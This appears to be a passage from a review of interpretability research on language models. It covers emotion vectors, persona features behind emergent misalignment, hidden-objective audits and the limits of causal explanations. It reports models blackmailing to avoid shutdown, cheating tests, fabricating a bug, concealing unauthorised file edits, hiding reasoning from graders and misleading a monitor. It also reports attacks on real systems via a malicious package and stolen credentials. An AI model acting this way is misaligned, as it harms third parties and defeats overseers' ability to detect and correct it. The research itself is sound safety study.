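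Let μₑ be the average activation for emotion e and μ̄ the average over all the emotions. The difference between them can still include things unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the main directions that accounted for half of the variation there, and removed those directions from every vector:

vₑ = (I − UUᵀ)(μₑ − μ̄)

The columns of U are the directions to remove, and I is the identity matrix.

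The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. As the painkiller dose a user reported taking rose to a dangerous level, the vector for "afraid" became more active, although the rest of the message stayed the same. The vectors differ mainly in valence, the pleasantness of an emotion, and their positions along this dimension correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of it. The next dimension correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, the intensity of an emotion.

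To connect the vectors with preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would prefer, presenting every pair in both orders for a total of 4,032 pairings. They compared the logits of "A" and "B" and converted the results to Elo scores. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

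They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the activation of the emotion vectors on the words that named the activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

The steering experiment added an emotion vector to the model's activations on the words of half the activities. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities started with equal Elo scores, the model would choose the steered one 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion vector's activation had predicted preferences. How well a vector predicted preferences was therefore a good guide to its causal effect, which is often not true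 of probes.

The 35 emotions provide fewer than 35 independent tests, because many of the vectors share a valence dimension, running from unpleasant to pleasant, that could produce much of the pattern by itself. The steering was also strong, at half the typical activation length across several middle layers, whereas Gilg and colleagues used at most 6% at one layer of Gemma. Such a large change could make the model represent "format data into tables" as something blissful. Its choice would then change because it represented a different option, rather than because it evaluated the same option differently.

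### Blackmail and cheating

The emotion vectors also affected behavior that nobody had offered the model as an option. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased the early version's rate, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

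Other emotions had effects that a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant would not predict. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, although nervousness is unpleasant.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in coding tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a solution that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and fell once the tests passed. Steering with "desperate" made the model cheat this way more often, while steering with "calm" reduced the cheating. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model had outbursts in capital letters as it cheated. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much,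 but the written reasoning sometimes sounded composed, so someone monitoring only the text for signs of pressure would have missed those cases. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the emotion vectors also influence sycophancy.

An active emotion vector may have nothing to do with the assistant. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector was also active while the model read other people's desperate emails. Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings at the end of a user's message had little relation to those just before the model's reply (r = 0.11). The later readings predicted the reply's emotional content much better (r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the earlier ones), so they are more useful for explaining what the assistant does next. These results are not a claim that the model feels anything.

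### Replications on open models

Other researchers have reproduced how the emotion vectors are arranged, but not their effect on preferences. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) used a smaller set of stories with two open models. The main dimension correlated with human ratings of valence at up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Correlations for arousal were less consistent, reaching at most 0.21 with stories written by Apertus but up to 0.45 with stories written by Gemma.

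In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) generated 205,200 new stories with Sonnet 4.5 and ran them through the base model Gemma-2-27B. The correlation with valence was 0.72, so post-training isn't needed to produce this structure. But the correlation was already 0.48 in the token vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has combined any words. So the arrangement of emotion representations by valence is weak evidence that a model uses them to choose.

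Neither study changed the activations to test their effect. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) did this in two small Qwen2.5 models, but it tested how well they judged whether a text was positive or negative. On tweets, removing the emotion directions reduced accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than random removals of matched size. On film reviews, none of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The best independent support for the preference result comes from Gilg and colleagues, who steered Gemma with a vector from a different source.

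### Trading points for pain and pleasure

A model's choices can also change when the prompt links an option to a sensation. In 2024, Keeling and colleagues found that some models gave up points in a game to avoid "pain" or obtain "pleasure". Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked inside Gemma-2-9B-it for the cause. The model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Some prompts attached pain to 3, and others attached pleasure to 2.

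| Stated consequence | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Pain for choosing 3, rated from 1 to 10 | 99.2% | 0% |
| Pain for choosing 3, described in words | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, rated from 1 to 10 | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, described in words | 0.25% | 99.25% |

These choices hardly look like a trade-off between points and pain or pleasure. The model avoided choosing 3 even when the pain was only 1 out of 10. It nearly always gave up a point for pleasure rated with a number, but almost never for pleasure described in words, even as "exhilarating".

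A probe perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts from the earliest layers onward. This is unsurprising, since every prompt contained the word "pain" or "pleasure" and the researchers tested the probe on the same prompts they had fitted it to. A baseline that used only word counts scored 0.741, where 1 is perfect. That is oddly low, because counting just those two words would separate the prompts. The gap between the probe and the baseline therefore isn't good evidence of a deeper representation.

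The interventions had little effect. Bianco and Shiller measured the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3", which averaged 1.25. This means that when the model picks 2 or 3, it picks 2 about 78% of the time. At layer 15, adding the direction from pain to pleasure at a strength of 200 raised the difference to 2.19, and subtracting it lowered the difference to −0.31. Small changes along this direction had almost no effect. Pushing directly towards the word "2" at the same strength raised the difference by about 50, so the method was able to change the output. Removing the pain–pleasure direction lowered the difference by only 0.125.

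The researchers suggest that many components jointly determine the choice. They examined only the first 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, so another possibility is that later layers determine it. The study shows that Gemma represents whether a prompt mentions pain or pleasure, but it does not show that this representation determines the choice.

### An axis for whether the approach is working

After choosing an approach, a model can continue with it or abandon it. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked in Qwen3-8B for a representation of "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning how likely the current approach is to achieve the goal.

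The researchers built the value axis from 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. In the first paragraph after the player discovers the rule, the value should rise once the dash appears. The axis is the average activation after that point minus the average before it. For 25 new rules, it distinguished text before and after that point with an AUROC above 0.95. However, the later text might differ for reasons other than value, so the tests on unrelated tasks are more informative.

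On 455 competition maths questions, the model's activations lay further along the axis when it said its answer was correct, and they dropped just before it wrote phrases such as "Wait". Steering the activations up the axis made the model more confident and less likely to reconsider, and steering them down did the opposite. In programming tasks, steering up also made the model write fewer comments.

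Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The preferred word had the highest value among the options in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% after. The copies also wrote fewer comments when they had to use their preferred word in variable names, as if they were more confident in the code.

Despite this result, the axis may not measure preference, because raising an option's value in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often. The researchers conclude that the axis reflects the assistant's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable the word is. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector had a large effect when they applied it to the words of an option, so the two directions probably have different functions. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the preference vector also failed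 to steer a Qwen model.

Success and emotion may still be related inside a model. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) trained models in an emotionally neutral maze and derived a vector from the moves that led to punishment. This vector aligned with negative emotion concepts, and steering with it made the models describe themselves more negatively.

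### Whether a vector that moves choices shows what the model wants

In a functional sense, wanting something could mean representing it as good and tending to choose it because of that representation. Gemma's preference vector fits much of this description because it predicts choices, changes when preferences change, and alters choices when used for steering. But the removal experiment doesn't establish whether Gemma's ordinary choices depend on the vector.

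The vector also responds to much more than goals. It separates true statements from false ones, like the shared axis for "good" and "true" that Lu and colleagues found, so it may represent general approval. Gilg and colleagues tested it outside pairwise choices. Steering Gemma with the vector on every token raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, but also led the model to refuse some work as beneath it. Steering in the opposite direction led Gemma to refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns to justify this.

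Wanting an outcome usually involves working towards it, but Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt that a vector for choices affects effort. Researchers could test this by steering with the preference vector while a model works on an assigned task and measuring the quality of the result.

Another objection is that the preferences belong to the assistant persona and not to the model. The assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's utilities at +0.243, even though those utilities correlated negatively with the assistant's. A probe that only repeated the assistant's preferences would have done worse than chance. Gilg and colleagues found that probes also did better than such repetition would for all 42 ordered pairs of the seven personas. Steering with the assistant's vector also controlled the choices of all six other personas.

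The personas thus seem to represent options as good in partly the same way, but differ in which options they represent as good. Steering could make the evil persona choose helpful tasks, which doesn't fit the alternative explanation that the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely. In open-ended answers, however, the same vector made the evil persona more evil but didn't make the default assistant evil. A high reading therefore indicates that the current character favours something, and interpreting it requires knowing which character is active.

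Some people think that a single agent with its own preferences lies behind all the personas. If that agent resembled the assistant, the predictions of probes trained on other personas should be skewed towards the assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues found that the predictions were skewed mostly towards the preferences of the persona each probe was trained on, and no more towards the assistant's than towards those of several other characters. This is evidence against an assistant-like agent behind every persona, but it doesn't rule out preferences that a linear probe can't detect or that don't affect choices between tasks.

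The default assistant still has a special status among the roles a model can play. In one example, Gemma was told to play the evil persona and asked what makes a meaningful life, but it refused and answered as a harmless assistant. Training can also change the default character itself, and the evidence is mixed on whether a probe made before that training would still work. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the original model predicted the preferences of eleven characters created by further training better than the original model's preferences did. But when the researchers trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be sadistic, the original probe's predictions correlated at only −0.10 with the model's new preferences. A developer who relied on the old probe could therefore miss that training had given a model harmful preferences.

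## Explaining harmful or deceptive conduct

Training can also damage a model's default character by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training data and the answers don't explain this effect, because the flawed programs contain no instruction to harm people and the answers don't show how training on the programs led to the malice.

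### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the connection in GPT-4o's activations. They first reproduced the effect by training each of several copies of the model on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then asked each copy 44 questions that might bring out misconduct. When they asked a copy trained on wrong answers about cars for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

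Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, the researchers suspected that training had strengthened something the model already represented.

To find it, they compared the model before and after the extra training, a method called model diffing. They ran both versions on the 44 questions through a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and calculated how much the average activity of each feature j had changed:

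Δⱼ = E[zⱼ after training] − E[zⱼ before training]

Researchers took 1,000 features whose activation had increased greatly in retrained copies of GPT-4o and steered the original model with each. They kept the ten that produced the most misconduct while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent. The strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in web text and on jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a role. Adding it made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misconduct in the retrained copies. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

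These features suggest how narrow training could have broad effects. A character who gives bad advice is more likely to produce the wrong answers in the training data, so training strengthens that character, including the rest of its conduct. The retrained o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 samples of correct code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Such an easy reversal is easier to explain if the earlier training had strengthened a character than if it had erased what the model knew about right and wrong.

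The internal evidence also appeared before the answers showed any misconduct. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, but answers to the 44 questions showed no misconduct until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is less impressive because the researchers had ranked the features by how much their activation rose in nine of those misaligned models. The feature is also only part of the explanation. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, and no retrained model's pattern of misconduct matched the pattern produced by any single feature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what misconduct to look for and which questions elicited it.

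### What later work confirmed and disputed

Similar features exist in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after harmful training. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while those for safety and for being an assistant became less active. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

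A feature found by comparing a misaligned model with its original might be a result of the harmful training rather than a cause of the misconduct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before training any misaligned model and comparing their effects with those of random directions. If the persona directions then control the misconduct, they can't be merely a result of the harmful training.

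*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes two possible effects of harmful training, a shift of the assistant towards harmful characters and a collapse in the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes training a model on harmful data while a second objective preserves how the original model answers questionnaires in the voices of different characters. If the assistant still turned malicious, a shift alone would be enough to explain the misconduct.

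### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from a named trait, whereas model diffing finds features that nobody has named in advance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the persona vector method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure produces responses with and without the trait, and the difference between their mean activations is the persona vector. Developers can monitor activity along this vector while a model runs, or subtract it to suppress a trait that training has introduced.

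The same approach could in principle predict what a model will learn from a dataset before training. Researchers take the activations for the dataset's answers, subtract those for the model's own answers, and measure how far the difference points along each trait's vector. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested this with 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health, and usually predicted better than chance which values would gain or lose most. On a dataset of buggy code, the model's activations predicted the changes moderately well, while a text encoder could not. Datasets of bad financial, medical and sports advice also pointed in nearly the same direction, which fits the idea that they teach a similar character.

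However, the study calls its overall results "somewhat inconclusive". Many of the values rise and fall with a model's general tendency to refuse, so a method that predicted only whether the model would refuse more or less could appear to predict dozens of separate values.

### A model with a hidden objective

A hidden objective is harder to detect than emergent misalignment, which is easy to notice once someone asks the right questions. To test auditing methods, Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden objective in 2025. They trained it to believe that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, have a fixed set of biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model exploits these biases and conceals this. Three of four auditing teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data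 and attempts to make the model reveal itself. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed to find it.

Natural language autoencoders later let an AI agent identify such an objective without the training data. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues studied the model with the Jacobian lens, a tool that needs less computation and lists the words that an activation tends to make a model say. They read the activations just before the model answered requests such as "What is 17 times 23?" and "Give me a recipe for banana bread". "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds of request they tried: unrelated to the biases, related to them, and about the model itself. Neither word appeared in a baseline model without the objective, or when they used the older logit lens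 on the trained model.

The readout gave auditors a lead that the transcript did not, because an answer about multiplication contains no trace of a hidden objective. But an auditor who didn't already know the objective would have had to pick out "reward" and "bias" from a list that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot". And because the words appeared even for arithmetic, they may show that the model constantly represents the topic of its extra training, not that it was pursuing the objective at that moment. A more direct test would be to remove the two words' directions and check whether the model still adds chocolate to banana bread.

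### Deceptive words on ordinary coding tasks

The same study examined a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had taught to cheat on coding tasks. They first trained it on synthetic documents that describe ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on real coding environments, where it learned to cheat. After a final stage of safety training, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as a coding agent.

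Gurnee and colleagues gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests, made it begin its reply with "I", and read the activation at that word. For a request to write a function that checks credit card numbers, the baseline's readout contained words such as "code" and "request", while the other versions' readouts were dominated by words such as "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". Across the 40 requests, the baseline showed almost no words of this kind. None of the versions showed them on requests unrelated to coding, which matches where the model misbehaves.

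Words such as "secretly" were already common after the first stage, before the model had practised cheating, so they don't necessarily show an intention to deceive the user. At that point they might have reflected what the model had read about AI models that cheat. Reinforcement learning then made the words more frequent and safety training made them less frequent, which suggests that they are related to the model's conduct. The readout looks useful for choosing which models to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the model meant to sabotage the credit card checker.

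### Blackmail when the test no longer looks like a test

Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario, where the model can threaten to expose the affair of an executive who plans to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and the start of "blackmail" on the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" on the announcement of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

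The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of this last kind, such as "fictional", "scenario" and "benchmark", from the model's middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal:

| | Said in its reasoning that this was a test | Attempted blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 71% | 0 of 180 runs |
| Test-related directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 runs |

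So recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour, but not the only one. The altered model still declined in the large majority of runs, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. The original transcripts alone show that the model often mentioned the test and never attempted blackmail, but they don't show how much recognising the test affected its behaviour.

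The 7% rate doesn't estimate how often the model would blackmail someone in real use, because the scenario was designed to make blackmail tempting and the removal kept the model from representing anything as fake in its usual way, even emails that give good reason for suspicion. The words "leverage" and "blackmail" show that the model detected the opportunity, but they are weak evidence of intent, since the unchanged model declined every time. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail in an early version of the same model, which suggests that its emotional representations also contribute.

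### Audits of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on transcripts from pre-release audits of models. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 was given fake search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead. Judging by the transcript alone, it might have overlooked the results or failed to understand them. But while the model was reading them, the lens showed the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so it had apparently recognised the results as a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it. This explains why the model ignored the results, but not why it made up others.

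In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared on the word "add", before the model's text mentioned anything deceptive. This is evidence that the model represented the bug as fake while deciding to add it, and hadn't just confused its own edit with the original code.

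Such words can also mislead. When Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything. The researchers trace the word to the system prompt, which described tool use as private. A reader could still take it as a sign of a plan to deceive, because the word alone doesn't indicate who is hiding what from whom.

### Training a model to voice its principles

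If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it acts without interruption. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers started 10,000 tasks with the model, stopped each at a random point, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model then wrote a short reflection while it could see twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then deleted the principles from the examples and trained the model to produce the reflections without them. They trained it only on the reflections, not on the actions in the tasks.

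They tested the model without asking it to reflect. In the first test, it had to report on work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. In the second, it played a professional with a secret instruction to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks to increase fees. A judge model scored its answers from 0 for honest to 1 for dishonest. The training also made words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more prominent in the lens, so the researchers removed the directions for these words and tested again:

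| Test | Model | Dishonesty | After removing the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fabricated bug | Reflection-trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Secret instruction | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Secret instruction | Reflection-trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the fabricated bug, removing these concepts undid most of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. The training therefore seems to have made the model more honest by adding the concepts to its internal processing. The transcripts alone would have shown that honesty improved but not how, because the model never wrote a reflection in the tests.

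The explanation is much less complete for the secret instruction. Removing the directions also made the original model more dishonest, so part of the effect had nothing to do with the training. With the directions removed from both models, the trained one was still 0.25 points more honest, down from 0.33. So about three-quarters of the improvement depended on something else, perhaps concepts missing from the researchers' list or changes that the lens can't detect.

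### Internal evidence from real misconduct

Developers have also examined activations after unstaged misconduct. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file it shouldn't have been able to access, then removed the code and described this as innocent tidying. Features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and a verbaliser described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in one training episode the model also reasoned about how to keep a grader from noticing its actions, but didn't write this reasoning in its scratchpad. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

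In the file-editing case, the internal evidence contradicted the model's own explanation. Two methods that agree are stronger evidence than one method alone, but the verbaliser could have inferred the motive from the actions, as a human reader might. For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic likewise concluded from interpretability analyses that, while the model takes reckless actions, it is aware that they are transgressive.

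The most detailed investigation concerns cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation.

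In July 2026, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. It withdrew this explanation in September, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their words alone. The strongest evidence against the explanation came from experiments on the transcript. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence by itself, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly said so for only 1% of its actions. When the researchers edited the transcript at one point to make the internet look more real, the share of runs in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still continued with its plan about as often as before, and abandoned that route only when a message stated unambiguously that the target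 was on the public internet.

The investigators also looked for signs of doubt that were missing from the model's written output. They used natural language autoencoders and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. When the model called its environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. For 44 of 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the verbaliser's descriptions indicated that something was real. One described a cryptocurrency wallet as real and funded, while the model's reasoning assumed that the simulation would supply the money.

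Anthropic calls these results weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. The results for the 44 actions call for particular caution, because copies of Mythos 5 usually recognised this evidence as real when they saw it out of context. The verbaliser started as a copy of Mythos 5, so it may have recognised the evidence as real itself, even if the model hadn't during the incident.

Signs of rationalisation also appeared in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 insisted that its actions were harmless. A typical description was "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may only summarise the text. An internal research model that attacked other companies' systems offers a slightly better comparison. The signs appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it would never attack a real target but carried on anyway. They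 did not appear reliably in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. But at a rate of 5%, a small comparison group could easily contain none by chance.

The investigators could explain Claude Opus 4.7's attack without using activations. The model wrote that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. Evidence that the company was real made no difference. A banner prohibiting access reduced the rate of actions against the target from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

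In the Mythos 5 case, the written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in that transcript because the talk of a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. When the researchers hid the reasoning and left only the messages and actions, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026)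 recreated the situation in simulations and studied the model's actions, writing and answers to questions. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning states that nothing is real.

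## Judging whether an explanation is reliable

Anthropic withdrew its first account of why Mythos 5 attacked real systems after further experiments counted against it. Tests are often less decisive, and two incompatible explanations can both pass every test that researchers try. Readers therefore need to know whether the published explanation passed a test and which rival explanations that test could have ruled out.

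### One network, many explanations

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. It computes the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. It has two hidden units, p and q:

p = a + b, q = ReLU(a + b − 0.5), output = 3p − 4q

| Inputs equal to 1 | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

A researcher might explain the network by treating each unit as a logic gate that is on above some cut-off. With cut-offs of 0.5 for unit p and 1 for unit q, p means "at least one input is 1" and q means "both inputs are 1". With cut-offs of 1.5 for p and 0.25 for q, the meanings swap. Either way, the output is on when the "at least one" unit is on and the "both" unit is off, and the explanation fits all the inputs.

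Activation patching can distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose the researcher runs the network with one input at 1 but copies in the value of p from a run where both inputs are 1. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, which still counts as on. The first account predicts this, because "at least one" was already on. The second predicts that the output will switch off, because the patch turns "both" on. The second account is therefore wrong, while the first correctly predicts the result of every other swap of this kind.

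Swapping activations doesn't always narrow the possible explanations to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, or sub-networks, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of roughly 45,500 explanations.

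The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. XOR can be computed as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps. They took two such algorithms and looked for groups of neurons where swapping activations always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

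As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow these to one, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should rule out an otherwise equally good explanation.

Language models might suffer less from this problem because they have to use the same neurons for many tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although going beyond four gates made little further difference. But in a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers accept that toy networks may not be representative, and ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why it would.

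### Causal abstraction and its limits

Causal abstraction is the formal theory behind these swaps. In this theory, an algorithm is a set of variables with rules for computing each one from others. The algorithm describes a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. Researchers estimate how closely a network meets this condition with interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In the example with p and q, the first account scores 100%.

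A concept rarely has a neuron to itself, so researchers usually transform the activation h with a reversible map φ before they swap anything:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some of its numbers taken from another run)

If φ is a rotation, this amounts to patching along directions in activation space. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear, and some concepts seem to have nonlinear representations.

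Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the map φ, researchers can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output has some activation that leads to it. Roughly, a flexible enough map can do the algorithm's computing itself, using each activation as little more than an identity number for the input that produced it. The map looks up that input, works out the algorithm's variables for it, and after a swap returns an activation that produces the required output.

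In experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, even though those models can't supply the right name in sentences about Mary and John. If such maps are allowed, someone could appear to show that an untrained network decides whether to refuse a request by checking whether it is harmful and then whether the user is a doctor.

Restricting φ to linear maps removes the problem, but the analysis then misses anything the network represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They did find that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. This suggests fitting a map of the same complexity to an untrained copy of the network and reporting how much more accurate the trained network's map is.

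### What untrained networks can look like

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* pointed out that probes and sparse autoencoders, which make no causal claim, can also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A random network still receives meaningful text. The word "poison" enters it as the same vector every time, and random layers usually preserve the difference between that vector and others. A dictionary trained on the activations could therefore contain an entry that responds to "poison" and "venom", which a language model would label "toxic substances". The label would accurately describe the text, but it would provide no information about what the network had learned from training.

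Defenders of these methods can reply that this kind of baseline discredits only a score that trained and untrained networks share, and doesn't show that a trained network's features are meaningless. Bao and colleagues' truth probes passed the check easily, doing little better than chance on a copy of the network with random weights. Hollowell's result for emotions was less clear-cut, because the token vectors already contained much of the emotions' arrangement by pleasantness.

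A value-related feature is especially suspect if its label names a topic, such as weapons or privacy, because topics are easy to recover from words and even an untrained network could produce such a feature. An untrained network would be much less likely to produce a feature that responds to a betrayal described without any of the usual words for it.

### Predictions about new kinds of input

Rival explanations that fit a model's behavior on familiar prompts may predict different behavior on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a model refuses requests that are both dangerous and against its developer's rules. One researcher attributes the refusals to a representation of danger and another to a representation of the rules. Both explanations fit these refusals, but they predict different responses to a dangerous request that the rules allow, or a harmless one that they forbid.

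*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends turning an explanation into a prediction that could fail. For example, if a model's deception depends on one feature of a situation, the researcher should be able to name a minimal change to the prompt that stops it. Google DeepMind's team did this when it investigated models that resisted being shut down. The team also predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar prompts, but this prediction largely failed.

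Current methods seem to be weak at predicting whether a model's behavior will hold up when its input is altered. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions, such as the same triangle problem with new side lengths. Two preliminary classifiers were tested on a model with 8 billion parameters, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the activation at the end of the problem reached only 58%, with a margin of 7.5 points, even at its best layer. A classifier based on how confident the model was while it reasoned reached 69%, with a margin of 10 points. Similarly, a probe's reading on one harmful request may be a poor guide to whether the model will refuse a translated or disguised version.

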